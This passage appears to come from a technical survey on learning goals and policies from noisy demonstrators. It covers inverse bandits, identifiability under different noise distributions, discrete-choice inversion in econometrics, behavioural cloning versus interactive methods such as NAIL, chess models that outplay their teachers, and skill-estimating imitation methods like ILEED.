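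These results differ slightly from the one for teachers. If every option has its own error and the errors can take any values, the choice shares determine all the differences in utility. But a teacher's noise is in her weights and affects the options only through their features, so the data may leave some of the true weights undetermined, for example if two features always occur together. The optimal policy is still identifiable, which is enough for a learner that only has to act in the same environment. For a single choice with Gaussian noise, Noothigattu and colleagues give a practical method for finding that policy.

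### Noise that is never small

The condition on small noise matters, as the example of travellers choosing between a north road and a south road can show. Suppose the only feature is 1 for north and −1 for south, with a true weight of either 0.5 or −0.5. Each traveller's noise is between 2 and 3 in size and, whatever its size, is equally likely to be positive or negative.

The noise always outweighs the true weight, so the coin alone decides which road a traveller takes. Half of the travellers go north in both worlds, although north is better in the first and south in the second. The learner therefore cannot determine which road is better, even with complete information about the noise. It can guarantee at most a value of zero per trip, which is also what the average traveller gets. Lemma 4.2 and Theorem 4.3 are correct for this distribution, so they hold for some continuous noise distributions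 but not all.

It is hard to call these travellers like-minded, though. Everyone's error is at least four times as large as the true weight, so nobody's goal is close to the true one. If even one traveller in a thousand had noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the learner knew this, the better road would be identifiable. Three-quarters of those travellers would take it, raising its share to 50.025 per cent. But the learner would need tens of millions of travellers to detect such a small lead reliably.

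### Noise only on the features that matter

Another way to rescue the canteen example is to assume that the teachers disagree only about how much the important features matter, and all agree on which features are irrelevant. If the true goal depends only on taste and nutrition, then only the weights on those two features are noisy, and every teacher gives cheapness, speed, size and warmth a weight of exactly zero.

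The calculation by Noothigattu and colleagues is then correct. Each of the three goals leads to the same equal split among the three dishes, so the learner can't tell which dish is best. The best dish is worth 0.545 per meal and the others about −0.07, so no learner can guarantee more than about 0.13, which is the average teacher's value. The original conclusion therefore holds in full for any number of teachers.

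This pattern of disagreement seems at least as natural as the original one. People who disagree about how much taste matters may well agree that the tray's colour doesn't matter. But this pattern breaks the lemma's assumption that every feature has noise from the same distribution. The learner also loses the knowledge that the general argument relies on, because the noise now affects different features in different worlds. A learner that knew which features were noisy would know which ones mattered, and could order the right dish without watching anybody.

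### Noise with an unknown distribution

With no restriction on the noise distribution, two options and one feature are enough to make the better option unidentifiable. Suppose a canteen has cut its menu to dishes A and B, and let the noise be the amount by which a teacher overvalues A relative to B. In each of the following worlds, the noise averages zero:

| Better dish | Noise for 60% of teachers | Noise for 40% of teachers | Teachers who order B |
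|---|---|---|---|
| A, by 1 | −2 | +3 | 60% |
| B, by 1 | −1 | +1.5 | 60% |

In the first world, most teachers undervalue A by 2, which is more than its true advantage, so they order B by mistake. In the second, most teachers undervalue A by 1 and order B correctly. The learner sees 60 per cent of orders go to B in both worlds, so it can't guarantee a loss below 1/2, just as in the first example with the two roads.

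The average teacher loses 0.6 in the first world and 0.4 in the second. A learner that flips a fair coin loses 0.5 in both, so its worst case is better than hers. But no learner beats her in both worlds, because it would have to order A more than 40 per cent of the time to do better in the first and less than 40 per cent of the time to do better in the second. Theorem 4.3 holds only in this form for a learner that does not know the noise distribution.

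Each distribution in the table takes only two values, while the lemma is about continuous noise. Spreading each value evenly over a quarter of a unit on either side makes the distributions continuous without changing anyone's order. Blurring every value with a little Gaussian noise and adjusting the percentages slightly also removes the gaps around zero. Both distributions then have positive density everywhere and still average zero, and the two worlds still produce identical data.

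A learner choosing between two dishes does not need to know the whole noise distribution to resolve this difficulty. Komarova studies binary choices in which the learner knows a quantile of the noise, which here means knowing the fraction of teachers whose noise favours B. If the noise has positive density around zero, A is better exactly when B's share of the orders is below that fraction. When the noise is equally likely to favour either dish, the fraction is one half, so the majority orders the better dish.

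In the table, the noise favours B for 60 per cent of teachers in both worlds, and B also gets exactly 60 per cent of the orders. The rule can't determine the right dish in this case because none of the noise lies near zero. Once the gaps are filled in, the noise favours B for slightly more than 60 per cent of teachers in the first world and slightly less in the second. The learner would have to know this percentage very precisely to choose correctly.

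With three or more options, a single number of this kind is not enough. Komarova shows that if people maximise their utility but the noise can follow any distribution in a broad class that includes non-exchangeable ones, no fixed rule can in general recover the ranking of the options from their choice shares. In the two-feature canteen, for example, noise in taste and nutrition moves the scores of B and C much more than the score of A. A learner that wrongly assumed exchangeable noise would treat the three dishes as equally good.

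*A Distributionally Robust Random Utility Model* derives unique utilities from choice shares even when the distribution of the errors may be misspecified. But the two dishes in the table show that any such result must replace the known distribution with another assumption. Without one, the same shares fit opposite rankings, and a method that returns only one ranking will be wrong when the other is true.

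Even when noise is exchangeable, the most popular option may not be the best if teachers overlook some of the options. Suppose only half of the teachers notice dish A, while everyone notices B. Even if A is better and three-quarters of those who notice it order it, B gets 62.5 per cent of the orders. A learner that knew how many teachers overlook A could correct for this. With three or more options, Komarova finds that simple comparisons of the shares reveal the better option under every noise distribution only if the probabilities of noticing each option satisfy restrictive balance conditions. If those conditions fail, opposite rankings can produce the same shares, so a learner that knows these probabilities may also need to know the noise distribution to tell which ranking is correct.

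## Recovering the best option when the noise is known

When a learner knows the noise distribution and some teachers have weights close to the true ones, the teachers' average behaviour determines an optimal policy. Noothigattu and colleagues show how to compute it in the simplest case, an MDP with a single state. They call this the inverse multi-armed bandit problem. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, a gambler tries slot machines, or arms, to find out which pays best, whereas the learner in the inverse problem infers the best arm by watching other people choose.

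Each arm has known features, and each teacher picks the arm that scores highest under her own noisy weights. The noise is Gaussian and independent across weights, with a known standard deviation σ. The learner sees only each teacher's choice, so its data are the shares of teachers who choose each arm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) uses the name "inverse bandit" for a different problem, in which the person is still learning the arms' rewards. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that inverse problems have received much less attention than the design of algorithms for choosing arms.

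### Fitting weights to the shares

The experiments by Noothigattu and colleagues use the two-feature canteen menu with every score doubled. Dish A scores 1 on both taste and nutrition, B scores 2 and −δ, and C scores −δ and 2. Both true weights are 1, so A is worth 2 and the others are worth 2 − δ. If σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, about 112 of 500 teachers order A and 194 order each of the others, so a learner that served the most popular dish would choose B or C over the better dish, A.

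The method starts with a candidate weight vector *w* and computes the share of teachers *Q*(*w*)ₖ who would choose each arm *k* if *w* were the true weights. It then adjusts *w* to minimise the cross-entropy between the observed shares *Q̃*ₖ and the predicted ones:

−Σₖ *Q̃*ₖ log *Q*(*w*)ₖ.

This is smallest when the two sets of shares are equal, and minimising it is the same as choosing the weights that make the observed choices most likely. The learner then picks the arm with the highest value under the fitted weights.

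In the example, the weights (1, 1) predict the observed shares of 22, 39 and 39 per cent. B is at least as good as A only if taste matters at least 1.5 times as much as nutrition. The best-fitting weights that meet this condition are about (0.95, 0.63), which predict shares of 18, 49 and 33 per cent and make the 500 orders roughly 100,000 times less likely than (1, 1) does. By symmetry, the same is true for C. The learner can therefore be confident that A is best even though the fewest people order it. A is a moderate dish that suits few extreme tastes, and if the true weights were both zero, only about 6 per cent of teachers would order it.

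Gradient descent reliably finds the best fit if the cross-entropy is convex in *w*, because every local minimum of a convex function is global. Noothigattu and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.1) that the cross-entropy is convex if, for every arm, the differences between its feature vector and those of the other arms are linearly independent. With *m* arms, this requires at least *m* − 1 features. Under this condition, each predicted share is a value of a multivariate Gaussian distribution function, whose logarithm is concave.

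Convexity doesn't require linear independence. For any number of arms and features, the weights that make a given arm best form a convex cone, and the probability that Gaussian noise moves *w* into a convex set is log-concave in *w*. But linear independence does guarantee that some weight vector reproduces the observed shares exactly, as long as every arm was chosen at least once.

Noothigattu and colleagues also propose a test for rival explanations. For each other arm, the learner solves the same problem again with the added constraint that this arm is better than the one it first found. If any of these fits still matches the shares exactly, the best arm is not identifiable. With exact shares and known Gaussian noise, no such fit can exist. With a finite sample, measuring how much worse the best of these fits is, as in the comparison above, is more useful.

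### Where the commonest choice fails

Noothigattu and colleagues compared their method with picking the most common choice. They deliberately used hard cases, because in randomly generated problems the most common choice is very likely to be the best arm. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs, each with 500 teachers.

In one set of experiments, they fixed σ at 1 and varied δ from 0.01 to 3. The commonest choice is wrong when δ is small and right when it is large, with a tipping point that they put at around δ = 1. (Computing the shares exactly gives a three-way tie at about 0.9.) Their method reached a success rate of 100 per cent well below the tipping point. A large-sample approximation shows how few teachers need to choose the best dish:

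| δ | Teachers who order A | Approximate success rate of the method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 99.9% |

The method breaks down when δ is close to zero because A is then best only if the two weights are almost equal. A small sampling error in the shares of B and C can push the fitted weights out of that range. These failures do little harm, though, because serving the wrong dish loses only δ, which is half a per cent of A's value at δ = 0.01.

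Failures due to noise lost more value in the other set of experiments. There, δ was 1, so a wrong dish lost half of A's value, and σ varied from 0.01 to 5. Following the most common choice fails once σ exceeds about 1, while the method's success rate stays close to 100 per cent somewhat beyond that point before declining. At σ = 5, about 14 per cent of teachers order A, and the same approximation gives success rates of roughly 71 per cent with 250 teachers, 86 per cent with 500 and 96 per cent with 1,000. Noothigattu and colleagues likewise found that more teachers helped considerably at high noise levels. But once the noise is past the tipping point, more teachers only make a learner that follows the most common choice more certain to be wrong.

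When σ is large, the shares depend only weakly on the true weights, and the number of teachers required grows with the square of σ. To succeed 95 per cent of the time, the learner needs about 900 teachers at σ = 5 and about 90,000 at σ = 50.

### The same inversion in econometrics

Economists' discrete-choice models add a random shock to each option's fixed utility. *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) proves that the choice probabilities determine the differences in value between options if the researcher knows the distribution of the shocks. *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation* (Berry, 1994) similarly inverts market shares to find each product's mean utility.

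That leaves open whether every set of shares has utilities that produce it, which matters because estimated shares are never exact. Norets and Takahashi (2013), in *On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities*, proved that every set of positive shares has such utilities if the shocks have a density. If the shocks also have full support, meaning that every combination of values is possible, the utility differences are unique. Sørensen and Fosgerau (2020), in *How McFadden met Rockafellar and learnt to do more with less*, showed that the mapping between utility differences and shares is then continuous in both directions, so the estimated utilities converge to the true ones as sampling error shrinks.

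These results apply to the inverse bandit when the feature differences are linearly independent, because Gaussian noise in the weights then gives the differences between the arms' scores full support. The shares therefore determine which arm is best and how much the arms differ in utility. But if no teacher chooses an arm, the fit lowers its relative utility without limit, because any finite utility would give it a positive share. With 500 teachers and δ = 0.01, this happens to A in about one run in 18.

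Berry and Pakes (2007), in *The Pure Characteristics Demand Model*, study consumers who differ in their tastes for a product's features but have no separate taste for the product itself. The teachers differ in the same way. In their simulations, Berry and Pakes found that the most precise technique worked well but could be slow. Bonnet, Galichon and colleagues (2021), in *Yogurts Choose Consumers?*, treat the inversion as a problem of matching consumers with products, which turns Berry and Pakes's model into a convex program and avoids computing the predicted shares.

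### The wrong noise distribution

These methods all take the noise distribution as given, and a wrong assumption about it can reverse the answer. Suppose a canteen serves only A and B, and A is worth 0.2 more. Each teacher misjudges this advantage by *E* − 1, where *E* is an exponential random variable with mean 1. The errors have mean zero and standard deviation 1, but they are skewed, so 63 per cent of teachers underestimate A's advantage while a few overestimate it by a lot.

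A teacher orders A if *E* is greater than 0.8, which has probability e^(−0.8), or about 45 per cent. A learner given the correct distribution solves e^(−(1 − *v*)) = 0.45 and gets the correct advantage, *v* = 0.2. A learner that uses a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and standard deviation solves Φ(*v*) = 0.45, gets −0.13 and serves B. With 10,000 teachers, B's lead is about ten standard errors, so the second learner chooses the wrong dish with very high confidence.

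The learner could not detect a wrong noise distribution from the orders, because its model fits them perfectly. Norets and Takahashi point out that choice probabilities alone do not restrict the noise distribution unless the researcher restricts how utilities depend on observed features. An inverse bandit that satisfies the linear independence condition has the same problem, since its weights can produce any combination of utility differences. A longer menu with few features would let the learner check the noise distribution, because a few weights would have to fit many choice shares, and a wrong distribution would usually fit them badly.

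### From one state to many

Noothigattu and colleagues say that relaxing their assumptions is very difficult, and they know of no work that applies directly to the general problem. The closest theoretical work they found, by Syed and Schapire, requires the learner to know the sign of every reward weight, but teachers with noisy weights may disagree about the signs.

A 10 by 10 grid with four moves in each square has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 10⁶⁰, which is too many for the learner to estimate what share of teachers follows each one. The learner can instead use the teachers' average feature expectations. These are the gradient of a convex function *V*(*w*), the expected value teachers achieve on average, each by her own weights. Minimising *V*(*w*) − *w*·μ̂, where μ̂ is the observed average, therefore finds weights that explain μ̂. Sørensen and Fosgerau use the same kind of convex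 minimisation to characterise the utilities behind a set of choice shares.

The learner can compute the gradient by drawing many noise vectors, solving the MDP for each and averaging the results. With 1,000 draws per gradient step and 200 steps, it has to solve the MDP 200,000 times. This is feasible for a small grid but not for a large environment. Noothigattu and colleagues did not try such a method in their gridworlds.

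Hotz and Miller developed their estimator to avoid this kind of computation. Earlier methods solved the whole dynamic problem again for every set of parameters they tried, while Hotz and Miller express the value of future choices in terms of choice probabilities estimated from the data. But in their model, the random part of each period's payoff is independent of the person's history. Here, a teacher's noisy weights stay the same throughout, so her past choices carry information about her noise. The teachers who reach a given state may therefore have unusual weights, and their choices there may not represent the whole group.

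Partial trajectories cause a further problem for a learner that uses the full pattern of choices instead of the averages. A complete policy is optimal for a convex cone of weights, which is why the cross-entropy is convex in the bandit. But a single observed action may be part of several optimal policies, and the union of their cones need not be convex. Suppose the learner sees only the first move of the reader who starts at home. With weights of 3 for the library and −2 for riding, she rides because she wants to be in the library. With weights of −5 and 2, she rides because she loves cycling. With the weights halfway between, −1 and 0, she stays at home. Gradient descent may therefore get stuck at a poor solution when fitting weights to such data.

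Averaging the features avoids that difficulty but needs more data, because a trajectory through a grid depends partly on moves that went wrong by chance, whereas a canteen order shows a teacher's favourite dish exactly. When the noise in the weights is large, the averages respond only weakly to the true goal, and the required number of teachers again grows with the square of σ. Short trajectories also bias the averages. With the discount factor of 0.95 and the 30 steps used in the gridworlds, the steps after the cutoff carry 21 per cent of the total discounted weight, and watching more teachers for 30 steps each does not recover them.

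## Demonstrators who slip at random or differ in skill

A teacher with noisy weights carries out the wrong plan perfectly. Other people have the right plan and carry it out badly, because they press the wrong button or miss a turning. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model people like this. There is a clean policy π, which the learner wants to match. In each state *s*, a demonstrator follows it with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν, so she takes action *a* with probability

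(1 − η) π(*a*|*s*) + η ν(*a*|*s*).

The task lasts *H* steps, and after a slip the demonstrator continues from the state she ends up in. A slip is equally likely whether it reduces the reward a lot or not at all, whereas noisily rational people are less likely to make errors that lose more reward.

A learner that knows η and ν can subtract the noise from the observed probabilities and divide by 1 − η, so the clean policy is identifiable in every state the demonstrators visit. Sriraman and colleagues point out that it may not be identifiable when the noise is unknown. In the one-state example of the travellers on the north and south roads, if every slip leads to the worse road, the same 60–40 split fits both η = 0.4 with north better and η = 0.6 with south better.

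### The cost of learning from recordings

A policy can be identifiable and still take an enormous amount of data to learn. Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to recorded actions. With η and ν known, the natural version picks the policy that makes the recordings most likely once the noise is added. Sriraman and colleagues prove (Theorem 6) that the number of trajectories it needs is at most proportional to

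(1 − η)^−(*H*+2) × log|Π| / ε,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and ε is the allowed distance between the learned behaviour and the clean behaviour. The first factor grows exponentially with the length of the task:

| Slip rate η | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 240 | 46,000 |
| 20% | 15 | 110,000 | 7.7 billion |

The theorem assumes that the noise doesn't heavily favour actions that the candidate policies rarely take. This always holds if the policies are deterministic. Without the assumption, the number of trajectories needed is still exponential in *H*, but halving the error takes four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many.

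An example shows where the exponential comes from. A cyclist has to turn correctly at 50 junctions, and one wrong turn takes her off the route for good. If she has a 10 per cent chance of turning wrongly at each junction, she reaches the last one with probability 0.9⁴⁹, or about once in 175 trips. The clean policy reaches it every time, so the learner has to know what to do there. But by that point, nearly all the recordings show only what she does when she is lost. The same is true if the 175 trips come from 175 different cyclists.

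If she could correct a wrong turn at the next junction, the recordings would cover the whole route and the learner would need far fewer of them. Exponential growth is therefore a worst case, but Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid it in some environments with only three actions. Their lower bound has an extra factor of η, so at a slip rate of 10 per cent and 50 steps the two bounds still differ by a factor of about 12, besides the constants that both leave out. An earlier result that they cite shows that when the demonstrator never slips, longer tasks need not require more trajectories.

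### Asking the demonstrator along the way

Now suppose the learner rides the route itself and asks the cyclist at each junction which way she would turn. Her answers are still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but her mistakes no longer determine where the learner goes next, because it can ask again on later trips and follow her most frequent answer. Once it has worked out the correct turn at the first junction, it reaches the second every time.

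Sriraman and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called NAIL. It starts with equal weight on every candidate policy. In each round it follows a weighted mixture of them, queries the noisy demonstrator for an action in each state it visited, and shifts weight towards the candidates that best predict her answers once the noise is added. It needs a number of rounds at most proportional to *H*² log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²), which is polynomial in the length of the task.

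The polynomial bound isn't always smaller than the exponential one, though, so this particular guarantee is useful mainly for long tasks. At a slip rate of 10 per cent and 50 steps, *H*²/(1 − η)² is about 3,100, while the matching factor for recordings, under equally weak assumptions about the noise, is about 2,100. At 100 steps the figures are 12,000 and 420,000. The comparison is rough because both bounds leave out constants.

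A second algorithm does much better when the clean policy is deterministic, and it does not require η or ν. It requires only an upper limit α on the slip rate and an upper limit ρ on the probability that the noise gives any one action, with α(1 + ρ) < 1. The number of rounds is then at most proportional to log|Π| / (ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²), regardless of task length. For α = 0.1 and the worst case, ρ = 1, the factor multiplying log|Π|/ε is about 1.6, compared with 240 for 50-step recordings.

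Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas on small language models that learn from a teacher model. In one task, the student had to add 31 numbers, keep only the remainder after division by 7, and write down every running total. The teacher had a 0.2 probability of replacing each running total with a random digit from 0 to 6, and after its first mistake all its later digits were random. This is harsher than learning from a teacher who recovers after a slip. Only about 3 in 1,000 of the teacher's solutions contained no mistake.

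Students trained on these recordings learned nothing, even from more than a million of them. Two interactive methods based on the theory reached perfect accuracy. Two versions of standard on-policy distillation, a common way to train one language model on another's feedback, failed even though they also query the teacher about the student's own attempts. In standard distillation, the student samples each next digit from its own probabilities, so its mistakes lead to digit sequences where the teacher's feedback is useless. The successful methods always took the student's most likely digit. With a clean teacher, most methods worked, and students learned fastest from recordings.

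The other task was GSM-8K, a set of school maths word problems. The teacher solved 59.9 per cent of them at its normal setting and none when Sriraman and colleagues raised its sampling temperature, which makes its choice of each next word more random. The student solved 9.1 per cent before training. Training on recordings of the noisy teacher reduced its score to zero, as did standard distillation, while the new interactive approach raised it above its starting level. (The main text reports this improvement for only one version of the approach, but the appendix reports it for both.) So a teacher that never reached a correct answer could still improve the student, because some of its guidance on individual steps was good.

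### When the commonest action is right

The condition α(1 + ρ) < 1 comes from a simple comparison. Suppose the clean policy always takes the same action in a given state. Demonstrators then take that action with probability at least 1 − η. They take any other action with probability at most ηρ, where ρ is the largest probability that the noise gives any action. The right action is therefore the commonest one if

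1 − η > ηρ, which is the same as η(1 + ρ) < 1.

If slips never land on the right action, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It always holds when fewer than half of the actions are slips, and it can hold when most of them are. Suppose a station has ten exits and 80 per cent of passengers leave by a wrong one. If they spread evenly over the nine wrong exits, each of those gets 8.9 per cent of all passengers, which is still less than the right exit's 20 per cent. In samples of 300 passengers, a wrong exit gets more passengers than the right one only about once in 1,000 samples.

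But if half of the lost passengers follow the same misleading sign, 40 per cent of all passengers leave by that exit, and a learner that copies the most common choice goes the wrong way. The slip rate is 80 per cent in both cases, but the learner succeeds only when the mistakes are spread out enough that the right exit is still the most common choice.

Random slips don't favour any particular wrong action, so copying the demonstrators' most common choice works better here than in the canteen example, where noisy weights favoured the two extreme dishes.

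### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask in *Transcendence* when a model that imitates a group can outperform the group's best member. They first prove that a model that imitates the group exactly cannot do so if every member is equally likely to supply the answer to any question, because the model then earns the members' average reward and the best member earns at least that much.

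The result changes if the model always picks its most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among its demonstrators. In practice, this means sampling at a temperature close to zero. Zhang and colleagues show that, at a low enough temperature, the model outperforms every demonstrator if and only if the majority vote does. The vote does so when there is a single demonstrator whose slips are uniformly random. It also does so when each demonstrator is perfect on one part of the task and guesses on the rest, provided the test covers at least two of those parts.

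They tested this by training language models on the written moves of online chess games. The models received no rules and no picture of the board. Each trained only on games by players rated up to a limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. In 300 games each against a chess engine, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of around 1500 when the temperature was 0.001. At a temperature of 1, which reproduces the players' own mix of moves, they no longer outperformed the players they had learned from.

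The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the engine's estimate of the 1000 model's winning chances by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players make reasonable moves most of the time and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

The model trained with a rating limit of 1500 did not outplay the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. Their evidence is that moves varied less in the higher-rated group. But stronger players could agree more because they share mistakes or because more of them find the right move, and the amount of variety alone doesn't show which. The measurement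 also covers only positions that occur more than 100 times, so it leaves out most of the middle game.

### How many people, and what they know

In the cycling example, a hundred trips by one person were as informative as one trip each by a hundred people, because each slip was independent of the last. But people also have false beliefs that persist from trip to trip. If these beliefs differ between people, only observing more people can help.

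Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated this case in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, and gave each simulated expert a copy with some of the facts replaced at random. They trained a language model on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each had only 20 per cent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. Larger groups of experts led to better answers even though every run used the same amount of data, 10 million samples.

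Abreu and colleagues call this "skill denoising". They add that a vote fails when non-experts share misconceptions, as they often do. A learner may still do well by "skill selection" if people mostly speak about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that imitates everything written about law mostly imitates lawyers. The limit on exact imitation does not apply here because it assumed that everyone was equally likely to answer each question.

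Abreu and colleagues prove that exact imitation of two experts can beat both only if the better expert on a question also tends to be the one who answers it. This condition is not sufficient, because if one expert is better on every question, mixing in the other can only do harm, even if the better expert answers most of them.

In the simulation of skill selection, each expert knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts and was more likely to write about subjects she knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved as the experts kept more strictly to their subjects. However, the experts' wrong beliefs were random substitutions, so voting could also have removed many of them. The experiment does not show how well selection works when experts share the same mistakes.

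A learner can sometimes combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book, and another might know where that person was born. Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalisation and found it much harder. A model answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. When the model wrote down the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly.

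### Estimating each person's skill

None of these learners knew who had supplied which demonstration. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, add that information. Their method, ILEED, describes each state by a vector *f*(*s*) that records how much each of several hidden skills matters there, and each person *i* by a vector ωᵢ that records how good she is at each skill. Her skill level in a state is

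*q*ᵢ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*(*s*)·ωᵢ)),

which lies between 0 and 1. She follows the optimal policy with probability *q*ᵢ(*s*) and otherwise picks any action with equal probability. This is the earlier slip model with uniform noise and a slip rate that depends on the person and the state. ILEED adjusts the policy and both sets of vectors together until they make the demonstrations as likely as possible.

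With unlimited data, the optimal policy is always among the best fits, but other policies may fit equally well. Suppose that in some state, every demonstrator takes one of three actions 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. They could be perfectly following a policy with those probabilities, or less skilfully following a policy that takes the most common action 90 per cent of the time.

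The way skills connect different states can settle this. Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three states and two demonstrators:

| State | Skills needed | Optimal policy | Skill of demonstrator 1 | Skill of demonstrator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Almost 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | Both | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 3 | Second | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.14 | Almost 1 |

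Behavioural cloning averages the two demonstrators and gives the best action in state 1 a probability of 0.6, whereas ILEED recovers the correct 0.8. If the policy in state 1 were instead 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, demonstrator 1's skill level there would have to be 0.82. State 2 requires the same skill and also the one she lacks, so her skill level there could be at most 0.44, and she would take the first action nearly one time in five. She never takes it, so the learner can rule out that policy.

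Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED recovers the optimal policy uniquely when states are connected in this way, no other set of skill levels fits, and the learner knows the vectors *f*(*s*). The proof does not cover the practical case, where the learner has to estimate these vectors. If every state required a separate skill, the ambiguity would remain.

The ambiguity doesn't matter, though, if the learner only needs to act well. Uniform noise makes likely actions less likely and unlikely ones more likely, but it never changes their ranking, and neither does averaging over demonstrators of different skill. With unlimited data, the learner can take the most common action in each state without knowing which demonstrator took which action, as long as at least one demonstrator has some skill in that state.

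A learner needs less data if each action is labelled with the person who took it. Suppose one person in 100 knows which of ten actions is right and the others guess at random. The right action gets 10.9 per cent of the choices and each wrong one 9.9 per cent, so the learner needs about 19,000 observations for that lead to reach three standard errors. If the labels also identified the expert, one observation of that person's choice would be enough.

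Knowing who made each choice can also help when many demonstrators make the same mistake. Suppose the learner has worked out from many other states that three of ten people have a skill of 0.99 and the other seven have a skill of 0.01. In a new state with four actions, the three experts choose one action and the other seven all make the same mistake. Under the model, these ten choices are almost 50 million times more likely if the experts are right than if the other seven are, so the learner follows the experts. This works only if skill carries over from one state to another. A learner that lets skill vary freely between states could equally conclude that the three experts have low skill in the new one.

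Beliaev and colleagues first tested ILEED on simulated demonstrators. In a gridworld with obstacles, where one of ten demonstrators was almost perfect and the other nine acted almost at random, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behavioural cloning. In another test, three demonstrators each mastered one of three tasks and acted randomly 99 per cent of the time in the others. ILEED scored 0.70 over all three tasks, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. ILEED's score fell to 0.10 without the demonstrators' identities and to 0.19 without skill levels that vary by state.

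The gains were smaller with real people. On a robot task with demonstrations from six operators of varying ability, ILEED succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time on average over seven subsets of the data, while the strongest competing method succeeded 61.6 per cent of the time. With all the data, both succeeded 78 per cent of the time. When Beliaev and colleagues divided chess players into five groups by rating, ILEED ranked the groups correctly from their moves alone, although it played poorly itself. Letting skill vary by state improved the results only in the test with three separate tasks.

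A later method, IRLEED, applies the same approach to IRL, so the learner recovers a reward function as well as a policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) reports an average improvement of 30.3 per cent over maximum entropy IRL in one experiment with demonstrators of varying quality. Estimating skill does not remove the ambiguity that reward shaping creates.

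## Noisily rational demonstrators in several environments

Noisily rational people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so we can infer how serious a mistake is from how often they make it. We can't infer this from perfect demonstrators or from people who make mistakes at random.

### Reading values from frequencies

In each state, a noisily rational person takes action *a* with probability proportional to e^(*Q*(*s*,*a*)/λ). Here *Q* is the value of taking that action now and carrying on in her usual way, and λ is her temperature. At a high temperature she chooses almost at random, and near zero she almost always takes the best action. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference in value:

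*Q*(*s*,*a*) − *Q*(*s*,*b*) = λ log[π(*a*|*s*)/π(*b*|*s*)].

If λ = 1 and she chooses *a* three times as often as *b*, then *a* is worth log 3, or about 1.1, more.

The learner can measure the difference in value between two actions only if the person sometimes chooses the worse one. Suppose that one action is worth 1 more than the other, and that the learner knows λ and wants to estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.1. At λ = 0.1, the person chooses wrongly about once in 22,000 decisions, and the learner needs about 22,000 observations. At λ = 10, her choices are nearly random, and the learner needs about 40,000. The learner needs the fewest observations, about 230, when λ is around 0.42 and she chooses wrongly 8 per cent of the time.

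Cao and colleagues model her as maximising her reward plus λ times the entropy of her choices, so *Q* includes a bonus for varied choices later on. Suppose that the reader who chooses between home and library behaves like this, with γ = 1/2 and λ = 1:

| Action | Share of choices in that place | Logarithm of share | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 43.4% | −0.83 | 0 |
| Ride to the library | 56.6% | −0.57 | −1 |
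| Stay in the library | 90.6% | −0.10 | 2 |
| Ride home | 9.4% | −2.36 | 1 |

Cao and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the rewards consistent with such a policy are exactly those of the form

*f*(*s*,*a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) *v*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the next states *s*′, *T* gives their probabilities, and *v* can be any function of the state. Each choice of *v* gives one reward, under which *v* is the person's value function. A perfect reader's behaviour only imposed two inequalities on the four rewards, whereas these frequencies impose two equations. In general, with *n* states and *k* actions there are *nk* rewards and *n*(*k* − 1) independent frequencies, so *n* numbers remain free.

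Any two rewards in this set differ only by shaping, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. The learner can therefore set *v* to zero and solve the MDP with the logarithms as rewards. In the table, riding over and staying is then worth −0.67, staying at home −1.67 and riding back and forth −2.34. The true values are 1, 0 and −2/3, so the computed values are all 1.67 too low and their ranking is correct.

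Copying the most common action can fail, though. Suppose diners with the same γ and λ choose between a café with one dish worth 1 and a food hall with ten dishes worth 0.5 each. The entropy bonus for ten equally good dishes adds log 10, or 2.3, to the value of the hall, so 71 per cent of diners go there. If the learner uses the log probabilities of the diners' choices as rewards, going to the café is worth −1.24 and going to the hall −0.34. The café's only dish is worth 0, because diners there always take it, and each dish in the hall is worth −2.30, or −1.15 after discounting. The totals are −1.24 for the café and −1.49 for the hall, so the learner correctly concludes that the café is better by 0.25. The learner has to know which model applies, because if the diners' *Q* values did not include the entropy bonus, the same 71 per cent would mean that the hall was better.

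### More people in the same place

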